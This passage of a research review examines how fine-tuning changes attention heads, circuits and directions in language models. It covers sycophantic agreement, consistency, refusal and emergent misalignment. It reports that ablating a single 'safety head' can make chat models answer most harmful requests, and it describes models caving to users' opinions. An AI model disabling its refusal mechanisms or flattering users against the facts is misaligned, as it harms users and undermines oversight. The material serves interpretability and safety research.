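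Jain and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about using attention patterns as evidence. In their model, ablating the head whose attention shifted most under the agreeable characters had almost no effect. The head most specific to sycophancy looked unremarkable on every measure of attention. Neither study examined a base model, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning created the heads, changed them or left them unchanged.

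### Refusal and the meaning of "helpfulness"

The strongest result for a single head concerns refusal. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied two chat models from 2023, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5, both derived from the Llama 2 base model. Llama-2-7b-chat normally gave harmful answers to about 4% of the harmful requests in their tests. When the researchers ablated one of its 1,024 heads, chosen separately for each request, the figure rose to 64%. In Vicuna, it rose from 27% to 55%.

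Refusal may be unusually sensitive to small changes because the first few words strongly affect the rest of the reply. A reply that begins with "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal, and Lin and colleagues found that refusals were among the places where aligned and base models differ most. A single head that changes those opening words can therefore determine whether the model refuses. A style that runs through a whole reply doesn't depend on a few words in this way.

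Like any ablation, this one shows that the head is necessary but not what it contributes. Zhou and colleagues describe the safety heads mainly as feature extractors, which fits reading the request better than composing the refusal.

They also found that models fine-tuned from the same base model share some of their safety heads, and they take this as a sign that safety depends on the base model as well as the later training. Both models could have inherited these heads from Llama 2, so the overlap doesn't show that every training method acts on the same components.

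Zhou and colleagues report that the safety heads have little effect on "helpfulness", by which they mean scores on general tasks that measure knowledge and reasoning. A model could keep those scores while ignoring instructions, flattering its users or lecturing them. The finding therefore shows that a model can fail to refuse and still keep its general abilities, but it provides little evidence on whether the same heads help make a model a good assistant.

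### Fewer effects fit into ten heads as models grow

The models discussed so far for agreement and refusal all have between 3 and 9 billion parameters. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) ran one experiment on 22 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, of which 19 were instruction-tuned and three were base models. The experiment measured how a model's answer to one yes/no question affects its answer to the next, a simple form of consistency.

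Armstrong wrote six questions for each of 120 subjects, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess a game?", and paired them in both orders. He inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and measured the change in the second. He calls the change the coupling:

κ = ℓ(second answer, after "Yes") − ℓ(second answer, after "No"),

where ℓ is the log-odds of answering "Yes". If the odds of a second "Yes" are 3 to 1 after a first "Yes" and even after a first "No", the coupling is ln 3, or about 1.1. A negative coupling means that the first answer pushes the second the other way.

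The two conversations differ in a single token, which can influence later tokens only through attention. Some set of heads must therefore carry the entire effect, so this is about as favourable a case for heads as one could design. Armstrong ranked the heads using half of the subjects in each run. On the other half, he copied the outputs of the top ten heads from the "Yes" conversation into the "No" conversation. A share of 1 means that this reproduced the whole coupling. The table shows the instruction-tuned models, except for one later release of Qwen3-4B.

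| Family | Under 2B | 3–4B | 7–9B | 14B | 27–32B | 70–72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.07, 1.44 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 | 1.06, 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.41 | – |
| Llama-3.1 | – | – | 0.79 | – | – | 0.40 |
| Gemma-2 | – | – | 0.42 | – | 0.48 | – |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.52 | – | – | – |

In the three smallest models, the top ten heads account for the whole effect or more. Their share can exceed 1 because other heads have the opposite effect, and when Armstrong disabled the top ten in those models, the coupling changed sign. At 70 to 72 billion parameters, the top ten account for only 0.28 to 0.40 of the effect. The decline with size is uneven: in Qwen2.5, the share drops to 0.41 at 7 billion parameters, rises to about 0.6 and then falls again, while in Gemma-2 it doesn't decline between the two sizes.

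Part of this fall comes from counting only ten heads at every model size. The smallest Qwen2.5 model has 336 heads and the largest has 5,120, so ten heads are 3% of the total in the first and 0.2% in the second. The effect is still highly concentrated if 0.2% of the heads carry 28% of it, and ten random heads carried almost nothing in the large models. Large models do have specialised heads for this task, but most of the effect lies outside the ten counted here.

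This affects how much we can trust results from models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. A short list of heads that explains a behaviour completely at 1 billion parameters may explain about half of it at 8 billion and a third at 70 billion. The share also varies between models of similar size. It is 0.79 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.41 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two models in which Izawa and colleagues found their three style heads. In their own larger models, steering was effective at several layers instead of one, which also suggests that behaviours are less concentrated in larger models. The behaviour Armstrong studied is neither style nor sycophancy, so the exact shares will not apply to those two, but there is no good reason to assume that they stay concentrated when this behaviour does not.

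The share depends on training as well as model size. Armstrong compared three base models with instruction-tuned models of the same size and found that fine-tuning spread the effect over more heads in each case. The share fell from 1.06 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 1.24 to 0.52 for Mistral-7B and from 1.34 to 0.69 for Qwen3-4B. But Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release that Alibaba made from the same base as Qwen3-4B, has a share of 1.24, so the same behaviour is more concentrated in it than in the earlier release. The two releases differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but the result counts against the idea that all fine-tuning works through the same few heads.

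The prompt can also change which heads matter. In the main experiment, Armstrong instructed the model to answer as a member of the public taking a survey. In five of six models, the top ten heads from that experiment still carried between 0.52 and 0.88 of the effect when the prompt described a helpful assistant instead. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, they carried −0.70, meaning they pushed the answers the other way. Heads found under one system prompt may therefore not describe the model under another, including heads found with the persona prompts of Izawa and colleagues and of Jain and colleagues.

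### The assistant as a direction

In Armstrong's experiment, a direction in the residual stream stayed stable. Each first answer moved the activations along roughly the same line, whatever the question was about. Removing that direction across a band of layers left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while removing a random direction left at least 75% in the instruction-tuned models. The direction also affected other answers. In Qwen3-4B, removing it reversed about a third of the answers to questions asked on their own.

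The closest thing to a component for helpfulness is also a direction. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) studies a side effect of fine-tuning called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to give bad advice on one narrow topic can become malicious on unrelated topics. OpenAI looked for features that became less active in GPT-4o after such training.

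OpenAI found features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a learned set, here about 2 million. The activations came from the residual stream of a middle layer. OpenAI selected the 1,000 directions whose activity had fallen most and steered the misaligned models along each in turn. Seven of the ten that best restored good behaviour related to answering questions, explaining things or giving advice. The others included one for sad news and one for formal documents.

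Steering along the direction whose activity had fallen most worked best. It brought the rate of misaligned answers below 1% in every misaligned model, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. OpenAI calls this direction the "assistant persona" feature. It is most active at the marker that opens each assistant message. Steering a model along it produced clear, practical advice, and steering the opposite way produced whimsical, abstract text.

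This feature can restore helpful behaviour, but the evidence that a model depends on it is weaker. Many of the directions that best repaired misaligned models did little to misalign the original model when OpenAI steered it in the opposite direction. The analysis also could not have identified an individual head, because the autoencoder took its input from the residual stream, which mixes the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs.

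The direction probably existed before GPT-4o became an assistant, because OpenAI trained the autoencoder on the GPT-4o base model, and the web pages that activate the feature most are instructional and explanatory texts. Post-training may have only made the direction active at the start of every reply, and that change could have occurred in attention heads, MLPs or both.

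## Comparing the same circuit before and after fine-tuning

To learn whether fine-tuning created the heads behind a behaviour, researchers check whether the base model uses the same components for it, and in the same way. In the first detailed comparisons, from 2023 and 2024, researchers concluded that fine-tuning mostly builds on what the model learned in pretraining. Newer work supports this for attention heads, but the evidence is mixed for smaller units and for refusal.

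### A wrapper around an intact skill

Nobody has a full list of what a large model learned in pretraining, which makes it hard to say what fine-tuning added. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by using small transformers whose skills they had chosen. They trained some on strings of letters from an artificial grammar and built others with Tracr, which compiles a hand-written program into a transformer's weights.

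In the main experiment, pretraining taught the model to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. The letter was usually "a", but it was "b" in between 0.1% and 30% of the counting examples. The fine-tuning task was then to count only the b's. In some runs, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could learn to count b's or keep counting a's and add one.

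When b's had been very rare in pretraining, the model used the shortcut and failed at counting a's, as if it had lost the skill. But after fine-tuning with a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the skill and reduced performance on the new task. A probe could still read the number of a's from the middle of the network. Retraining on the old task restored perfect accuracy in about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had only learned to count b's. Jain and colleagues call the small addition a "wrapper" around the original skill.

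They found something similar in small language models that write children's stories, which they fine-tuned to stop using plot twists. One version of the fine-tuning cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining on stories with twists, the fine-tuned model used twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%.

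These results show that a handful of components can hide a skill without erasing it. But the components in the counting experiment were neurons, not heads, and the researchers had designed the task so that a small change would be enough. In the Tracr version, a higher learning rate and data without the shortcut did change which letters the model attended to. The pruning method also selects the neurons whose removal most helps the old task, so it finds a small set that can undo the change, though fine-tuning may have altered much else.

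### The entity-tracking circuit in Llama-7B

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) compared the same circuit before and after fine-tuning in full-sized language models. The task was entity tracking, which means remembering which object goes with which label. Each prompt puts seven objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and ends with "Box F contains the". The model should continue with "apple", and a random guess among the objects is right one time in seven.

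The comparison covered LLaMA-7B, Meta's 2023 base model, and three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna was trained on chatbot conversations that users had shared. Goat was trained on arithmetic with LoRA, and FLoat was trained on the same data with full fine-tuning. Arithmetic training considerably improved entity tracking, the task of recalling which object is in which box, although the training data included no such problems.

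To find the circuit, the researchers used path patching. Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for every later component, whereas path patching replaces it for only one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the original prompt and record the probability of the correct object, p_org.
2. Run a "noise" prompt with different objects, box labels and question, and store the activations.
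3. Run the original prompt again, but send the noise activation along one path, from one head to one later component. Record the new probability, p_patch.
4. Compute the score (p_patch − p_org) / p_org.

If the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the score is −0.25. The researchers first looked for heads with a strong direct effect on the model's output, then for heads that feed those heads, and worked backwards until they had four groups. This gave 90 heads, and removing those that contributed less than 1% left 72, about 7% of the heads in the model.

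The circuit finds the right object by its position in the list. The first group of heads gathers information around the box labels. A second group, at the label in the question, uses this to determine the object's position. A third carries that position to the last token, and a fourth uses it to find the object and copy its name. The researchers checked this by transplanting outputs from a prompt where the answer was, for example, the third object. The model then tended to name the third object in its own list, even though the two prompts had different labels and objects.

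Next they measured faithfulness, the accuracy of the circuit alone divided by the accuracy of the whole model. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average and left all the MLPs in place. They used the same 72 heads for all four models.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | 72 heads alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
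| Vicuna | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat | Arithmetic (LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat | Arithmetic (full) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored 0.01 or less, so the base model's circuit clearly persists. But its faithfulness of 0.89 overstates how complete it is, because most of that accuracy was there before fine-tuning. Goat's overall accuracy is 0.16 higher than LLaMA's, while the accuracy of the 72 heads is only 0.07 higher. The old circuit therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the improvement in both Goat and FLoat, and the rest depends on other heads.

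When the researchers repeated the search in Goat and FLoat, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original 72. A random set of 175 heads would include only about 12 of them. Fine-tuning seems to have kept the old circuit and added about 100 more heads that do the same kinds of work. The exact number is uncertain because path patching has no natural cut-off, so the size of a circuit depends partly on how many heads the researcher chooses to include.

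Prakash and colleagues then introduced cross-model patching to find the step that had improved. They copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from Goat into LLaMA. Copying the final group, which retrieves the object's name, raised LLaMA to Goat's full accuracy. Copying the group that carries the position also raised accuracy substantially. Copying from FLoat gave the same pattern. The base model can evidently use the tuned models' outputs, so fine-tuning had not made the encoding incompatible.

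This does not locate the weights that training changed, because the final group may only pass on an improvement made earlier in the network, like head D in the invented politeness example.

The study also provides only limited evidence about assistants. Vicuna is the only one of the three models tuned on conversations, and its entity tracking barely improved. A circuit is likely to survive fine-tuning that does little to improve the task it performs, even if that fine-tuning changed the components behind Vicuna's conversational manner.

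### Heads that follow a stated opinion

Agreeing with the user is closer to how an assistant behaves. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (September 2026) studied factual multiple-choice questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers correctly on its own but switches to a wrong answer on after the user writes, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)".

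For each head, they took its output at the last token without the opinion and inserted it into the run with the opinion. They scored the result as

effect = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion),

where Δ is the model's score for its original answer minus its score for the user's answer. An effect of 0 means that the head makes no difference, and 1 means that restoring this head alone undoes the opinion's whole influence.

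Two groups of heads had large effects. Heads in layers 0 to 16 bring the user's opinion to the last token, and heads in layers 17 to 31 retrieve the answer. To separate these roles, the researchers also used prompts with no opinion and the letters of two answers swapped, and only the late heads mattered on these. On the prompts with an opinion, restoring the four strongest early heads together cut the rate of agreement from 100% to 13.5%.

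They then ran the analysis on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B. A base model has no convention about who "I" refers to, so they replaced the opinion with a bare statement, "The answer is (B)", and repeated the test on the tuned model with the same wording. The two models shared seven of their ten strongest early heads and nine of their ten strongest late heads. With 544 early heads and 480 late ones, two random lists of ten would share about 0.2 heads on average. Even if both early lists came from the same four layers, they would share only 0.8 on average by chance.

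Fine-tuning made the early heads matter more. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Selection probably explains little of this gap. The researchers picked the heads that scored highest after tuning, which could exaggerate the increase, but the late heads, picked in the same way, averaged 0.118 after tuning and 0.117 before. Across all early heads, a fitted line has a slope of 1.33, so the typical increase was closer to a third than to a doubling.

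The effect is a share of each model's own shift in opinion, so a larger effect means that more of the influence runs through these heads, not that the tuned model agrees more often. Armstrong found the opposite trend for consistency between answers, with fine-tuning spreading the effect over more heads in three other models. Fine-tuning can evidently make a behaviour either more or less concentrated.

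The base and tuned models share seven of their top ten early heads, which is close to the overlap between different prompts within the tuned model. Changing from multiple-choice to free-form questions left eight of the ten in common, and so did moving the user's opinion to a second turn. Fine-tuning therefore altered the list only slightly more than a change of question format did. Replacing the stated opinion with simple doubt ("Are you sure?") altered it much more, leaving four in common. Genadi and colleagues studied this kind of doubt, so the heads they steered may have developed differently.

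Chen and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of only one model, using questions that both versions answered in line with the false statement. For stated opinions in that model, though, the results show fairly clearly that pretraining had already produced heads that let an assertion in the text affect the next answer, and that post-training increased their influence.

### When shared connections do not transfer

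Two models can use the same heads but connect them differently. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) therefore compares edges, the connections from one component's output to another's input. It studies anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts an estimate towards that number. The prompts mention a number from a slot machine, then ask an unrelated factual question with nine numerical options.

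Path patching every edge in a large model would take too long, so they estimated each edge's effect. They multiplied the change in the edge's signal when the number is present by the answer's sensitivity to that signal, which they averaged over several steps between the two prompts. They did this in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, before and after instruction tuning, and kept the top 5% of edges in each.

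The base and tuned versions shared 64% to 66% of these edges, compared with the 5% that two random sets would share. Within a single model, the edges for low numbers and the edges for high numbers shared 66% to 71%. By this count, instruction tuning again changed the circuit only a little more than changing the prompt did.

A functional test gave a different result. The researchers ran the prompt without the irrelevant number, but replaced the signal on every edge outside the chosen set with the signal from the prompt that included the number. They measured how much of the model's original preference for the correct answer remained. For low numbers in the base Qwen model, its own top edges preserved 0.917 of the gap between the two prompts, while the tuned model's top edges preserved only 0.291. In the tuned Llama model, its own edges preserved 0.408 and the base model's edges 0.166. Edges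 transferred better between base and tuned models for high numbers, and swapping low-number and high-number circuits within one model usually reduced the preserved share only slightly.

Two circuits can therefore share two thirds of their edges without being interchangeable. The remaining third may include edges that the circuit needs to work, and counting shared edges does not show which ones are essential. The same caution applies to the seven shared heads in the sycophancy study, because Chen and colleagues did not test whether the base model's heads would account for the tuned model's behaviour.

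The study also gives reason to doubt that whole components are the best unit of analysis. When Owusu and colleagues ranked components instead of edges, they recovered less of the effect from the same fraction of the network. On a scale where 1 is perfect, ranking edges scored between 0.92 and 0.97, and ranking components by the matching method scored between 0.60 and 0.71.

### How many neurons survive

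Evidence from neurons seems at first to contradict the idea of reuse. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (May 2026), Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra compared lists of MLP neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B for three tasks: distinguishing harmful from harmless requests, recalling capital cities and making verbs agree with their subjects. The list for each task contained the 200 neurons whose activity differed most between two sets of prompts.

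Only 8.5% to 29% of the neurons on a tuned model's list were also on the base model's list. The distribution of listed neurons across layers hardly changed. In Llama, the last three layers contained an average of 84% of them before tuning and 85% after. Herring and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning replaces individual neurons but preserves their concentration in late layers.

An overlap of 8.5% is small but far above chance. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers of 8,192 neurons each, so two random lists of 200 would share about 0.3 neurons on average, or about one if most of the neurons came from the last three layers. The actual lists shared between 17 and 39.

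It is also unclear how much of the turnover was due to fine-tuning. The paper's standard settings use only eight prompts of each kind, and the paper does not report how much the list changes when the search is repeated on the same model with new prompts. In Qwen, 14% of the neurons for harmful requests survived, compared with 12% of those for verb agreement. Post-training is meant to change how a model handles harmful requests, but there is little reason to expect it to change how the model handles basic grammar. An unstable ranking would explain the similar turnover in both.

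The table lists these overlaps beside the overlap expected by chance and, where the researchers measured it, the overlap between two versions of a task in the same model.

| Unit | Behaviour | Shared by base and tuned model | Expected by chance | Shared by two versions of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early heads | Following an opinion | 70% | 2% | 80% |
| Late heads | Retrieving an answer | 90% | 2% | – |
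| Edges | Anchoring | 64–66% | 5% | 66–71% |
| Neurons | Three tasks | 8.5–29% | Under 0.2% | – |

The overlap falls as the unit gets smaller, but that does not mean that fine-tuning changes small units more. A model has hundreds of heads and more than a hundred thousand neurons, so many more neurons have scores close to the cut-off, and small changes in score can replace much of the list. The last column is a better baseline than chance, and measured against it, heads and edges show only a small difference that could be due to fine-tuning. Without the missing figure for neurons, we can't tell whether fine-tuning changes them more.

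How units are selected matters as well as their size. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared "entropy neurons", which help regulate a model's confidence without changing which token it prefers. They identified ten in each model from the weights of the last MLP layer instead of from activity on a few prompts. Most of these neurons were the same before and after post-training, so neurons are not especially likely to be replaced just because they are neurons.

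### Truthfulness persists but refusal changes

Du and colleagues also compared how models represent facts, truth and refusal. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, examining the base model, the developer's Instruct version and a version that had received only SFT for each.

To find where a model uses factual knowledge, the researchers took pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They copied the residual stream from the true statement into the false one, one layer and one token at a time, and recorded where this pushed the model towards "TRUE". In the Llama models, the maps for the base and tuned versions correlated at about 0.98 or more. These correlations may be slightly too high, because the researchers first set the weaker half of the values to zero.

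They also transplanted these activations between models. Copying from the base model into the tuned one almost always worked, but copying the other way often failed. The tuned models could still use the base model's representations of facts, but they had developed new ones that the base model could not use. Prakash and colleagues, however, had successfully copied activations from arithmetic-tuned models into their base model. Arithmetic tuning is narrower, which may explain the difference, though the tasks and models also differ.

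To find a direction for truthfulness, Du and colleagues subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Post-training hardly changed this direction. A classifier built from the base Llama model's direction was within four percentage points of the tuned models' own classifiers on all six test sets.

The refusal direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones, changed much more. The base model's direction had little similarity to either tuned model's. When the researchers added each direction to the Instruct model's activations on harmless prompts, the model refused 100% of the prompts with its own direction, 98% with the SFT model's and only 8% with the base model's.

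Adding the base model's direction to the SFT model made it refuse 85% of harmless prompts, so the direction kept much of its effect after SFT alone. It lost nearly all of its effect in the Instruct version, which had been through several stages of training. This suggests that how much of the effect remains depends on the training, but the comparison can't show whether the training method caused the difference, because different organisations trained the two models on different data.

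All these measurements use the residual stream, so the new refusal direction could come from heads or MLPs, including old heads that now read a different signal.

An earlier study of DPO shows how hard such a change can be to locate. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues examined a model that had learned through DPO to avoid toxic text. According to Du and colleagues, the model kept the vectors that promote toxic text but learned offsets, distributed across the network, that bypass them.

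As an invented example, suppose an MLP neuron adds a toxic vector whenever its input is above zero, and its input in the base model is 0.60. Fine-tuning changes twelve earlier layers so that each lowers this input by 0.06. The input falls by 0.72 to −0.12, and the neuron no longer adds the vector, although its own weights have not changed. If a researcher restores any one of the twelve layers, the input is still −0.06 and the toxic text does not return. Testing one component at a time would therefore show no effect, even though the twelve changes together account for the whole effect.

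As in the wrapper finding, the old ability remains after fine-tuning. But Jain and colleagues could reverse the change by deleting a few neurons, whereas with distributed offsets there is no similarly small set of components to delete. A model can therefore keep an old mechanism whether the change is concentrated or widespread.

### Whether the layers that change most matter most

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether the important parts of a tuned model can be found by looking for the largest changes. They fully fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

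To measure change, they calculated the divergence between each head's attention weights before and after fine-tuning, which is zero when the two patterns are identical, and averaged it over the heads in each layer. They also checked how well each layer's activations could already predict the right output. To measure importance, they scored the edges in the tuned model with a method similar to that of Owusu and colleagues and took the components connected by the top 400 edges. Keeping only these components preserved at least 90% of the model's performance.

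The layers whose attention changed most were mostly not the ones with the most important components, and importance was concentrated in fewer layers than the changes were. So, at least at the level of layers, a large difference between two models is a poor guide to which parts the tuned model depends on.

The mismatch is less surprising if fine-tuning reuses old mechanisms. Li and colleagues measured which components the tuned model needs for the whole task, and many of these could have been essential before fine-tuning. In the sycophancy study, for example, the late heads were among the most influential in Llama-3.1-8B, and post-training barely changed their effects. A component can be important in the tuned model because it already did what the task required and did not need to change. Measuring what fine-tuning contributed would require a score based on the gap between the base and tuned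 models, like the one Sun and colleagues used.

The measure of change can also miss changes to a head's value and output matrices, because these can change while the attention weights stay the same. The size of the measured changes varied greatly between models, with average divergences of roughly 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and between 0 and 1 in Llama-2-7B. Results from small models may therefore overstate how much fine-tuning changes attention in larger ones.

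## Moving activations and attention between training stages

A circuit comparison can show that the same heads matter before and after fine-tuning, but not how much of the new behaviour they account for. Transplanting activations or attention between checkpoints tests this more directly, because it measures how far the recipient's behaviour moves towards the donor's. Prakash and colleagues used cross-model patching to study entity tracking, and researchers have now extended it to behaviours closer to an assistant's.

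Copying part of the tuned model's internal state into the earlier model tests whether that part is enough to produce the behaviour. Copying from the earlier model into the tuned one tests whether the behaviour depends on that part. The two tests can give different results, because a model with two separate routes to a behaviour can lose either one and still produce it. Copying the entire internal state always reproduces the behaviour, since it makes the earlier model equivalent to the tuned one. Copying a part therefore locates the change only if the part is small and copying other parts of the same size doesn't produce the behaviour.

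Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, copied whole layers from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base model. The test used 80 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, in which human annotators had marked one answer as better. Chaudhury subtracted the log-probability of the worse answer from that of the better one and measured how much each substitution raised this difference. Copying middle layers raised it most, and Chaudhury concludes that alignment is localised there.

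The evidence for this is weak. A peak at one layer does not identify the component responsible, and the pattern is hard to explain. If the transplant replaced the residual stream at every position, copying the last layer would make the base model's output almost identical to the tuned model's. A small effect at the last layer and a large one in the middle would then mean that the middle transplants pushed the base model well past the tuned one. A regression meant to confirm the peak identified only layer 8, and its coefficient was negative, so larger differences between the models at that layer went with smaller gains. The paper also describes the tuned model as a product of SFT in one place and of DPO in another, so its result provides little evidence about either method.

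### One set of heads for four kinds of cue

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, followed a single behaviour through each stage of post-training. They used multiple-choice questions with a cue, which is text that points to one option without giving real evidence for it. Their main experiments used four kinds:

- a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B"
- a fake earlier answer attributed to the model
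- an irrelevant fact about a wrong option
- an earlier example that shows the same question with a wrong label

A model caves when it answers correctly without the cue but chooses the cued wrong option with it. Each such question counts as a flip. The researchers also measured susceptibility, the increase in the cued option's probability when the cue is added. If the probability rises from 10% to 35%, susceptibility is 0.25, even if the model still answers correctly.

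To find the heads responsible, they patched one head at a time at the last token, as Chen and colleagues did for stated opinions. They ranked the heads by how many flips each patch reversed, then patched the top eight together on other flips. This reversed 92% of flips in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, all instruction-tuned. Patching random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The figure for Llama may be slightly too high because a fifth of its test flips were also used in the ranking.

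When the researchers left one kind of cue out of the ranking, the top eight heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the flips it caused in the two models they tested, so the eight are not simply two heads for each kind of cue. The effect was less concentrated in Qwen2.5-14B, where eight heads reversed 44% of flips and sixteen reversed 58%. No single head was essential in four of five models, where ablating the most influential head reduced caving by at most one percentage point more than ablating a random one.

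Gupta and colleagues divide the heads into two types. A reader head usually attends most strongly from the last token to the letter of the cued option. A writer head usually attends most strongly elsewhere, but patching it reverses many flips. There is mixed evidence that readers pick up the cue and pass it to writers, as the names suggest. The cued letter also appears in the list of options, so a head may attend to it because the model is already about to choose that option. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, patching individual readers reversed almost no flips.

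The researchers tested the path from readers to writers only in Gemma-2-2B. Patching three early readers reversed 17 of 76 flips, but only one when the researchers held the writers' outputs fixed. Patching three random heads from the same layers reversed ten flips, and three with the writers' outputs fixed. The writers therefore pass on signals from many heads, not only from readers.

### What assistant training changed

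To test whether post-training built these heads or left them much as they were, Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for three readers and three writers into the SFT version of Tulu-3-8B, an open assistant built on the Llama-3.1-8B base model. If SFT had taught these heads to follow cues, the model should have caved less often after the change. It chose the cued option on 80% of test prompts before the change and on 81% to 82% after it. In Gemma-2-2B, the figure went from 100% to between 95% and 99%. Copying the heads' key and value weights in Tulu also made no difference.

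This result might only mean that copying weights is too weak to change behaviour, so the researchers also copied weights from the SFT model into the base model. Copying only the MLPs of the first two layers raised how often the base model chose the cued option in chat format from 21% to 57%, and copying all of the first twelve layers raised it to 90%. The readers and writers, the heads that carry the effect, are in layers 15 to 20, so much of the change that made the model follow cues in conversation is in much earlier layers.

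Part of that rise occurred because the twelve copied layers helped the base model answer in chat format. Without a cue, the base model answered only 3% of the questions correctly in that format, and the copied layers raised this to 72%. A model that cannot answer in a given format has little chance to cave. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared base and tuned models in both chat format and plain text, using only questions that both models answered correctly without a cue. The table shows how often they caved.

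| Model | Plain text: base | Plain text: tuned | Chat: base | Chat: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.9% | 62.4% | 0.0% | 62.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.5% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1% | 58.4% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.1% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8% | 19.3% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.8% | 7.8% | 20.5% | 14.8% |

In chat format, tuning seems to create caving in the first four models. In plain text, which base models can also read, tuning reduces caving in every model except OLMo-2, although the reduction in Gemma-2-2B could be due to chance. Tuning increases caving in OLMo-2, but the increase is no longer significant when the researchers score the text the model writes. Researchers who compare a base model with an assistant only in chat format could therefore conclude that the base model lacks a mechanism when it only has trouble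 with the format.

Very little training was enough to make the base model follow cues in chat format. Gupta and colleagues trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model with LoRA on 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues. The model then chose the cued option on 86% to 94% of test prompts, compared with 80% for the full SFT model, trained on 939,000 examples. Patching the eight heads already found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reversed 54% to 73% of the new flips. Even training on 200 examples of computer code raised the rate of cued choices to 81% to 91%, and patching the same eight heads reversed 37% to 58% of those flips.

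Without a cue, the briefly trained models answered fewer questions correctly than the full SFT model did, and this may have made them easier to sway. But on questions chosen without regard to any model's answers, the model trained on 200 examples was as susceptible as the full SFT model, at 0.47.

Changing the context had a similar but weaker effect. Placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's susceptibility in chat format from 0.06 to 0.14. With the same text but no user and assistant markers, susceptibility was 0.04. In a related test, patching three writers reversed 48% of the flips that the dialogue turns caused, while patching three readers reversed 2%.

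The researchers also reproduced the effect of SFT by adding a single direction to the base model's activations. They computed the direction by averaging the difference between the SFT and base models' activations at the last token of layer 12, using prompts without cues. On new test items, adding it raised the base model's choice of the cued option from 18% to 87%, compared with 78% for the SFT model. A random direction had no effect. Layer 12 comes before all the readers and writers, so these were processing a changed input with the base model's original weights.

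### What reinforcement learning changed

Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, another open model family, have public checkpoints from each stage of training: SFT, then DPO, then RL on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. Susceptibility rose from the DPO checkpoint to the RL checkpoint in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the increases were significant after correction for multiple testing. Most were modest, such as 0.075 for Tulu-3-8B and 0.015 for OLMo-2-13B on cues of graded strength. Susceptibility did not change in Tulu-3-70B (−0.001), but the RL stage changed that model's weights 45 times less than the 8B model's, so this result is weak evidence of how RL affects large models.

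To see how RL had strengthened the effect of cues, the researchers swapped attention patterns between the two checkpoints. They ran the same prompt through both and recorded the attention weights A(i,j). They then reran one checkpoint with the other's attention weights in chosen layers. The recipient still used its own value and output matrices and its own MLPs, so the swap changed where its heads looked but not what they copied from each place. The researchers scored the result as

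M = (S_swapped − S_own) / (S_donor − S_own),

where S is susceptibility. As an invented example, suppose susceptibility is 0.30 after DPO and 0.36 after RL. If the RL checkpoint falls to 0.32 when it runs with the DPO checkpoint's attention patterns, M is 0.04/0.06, or about 67%.

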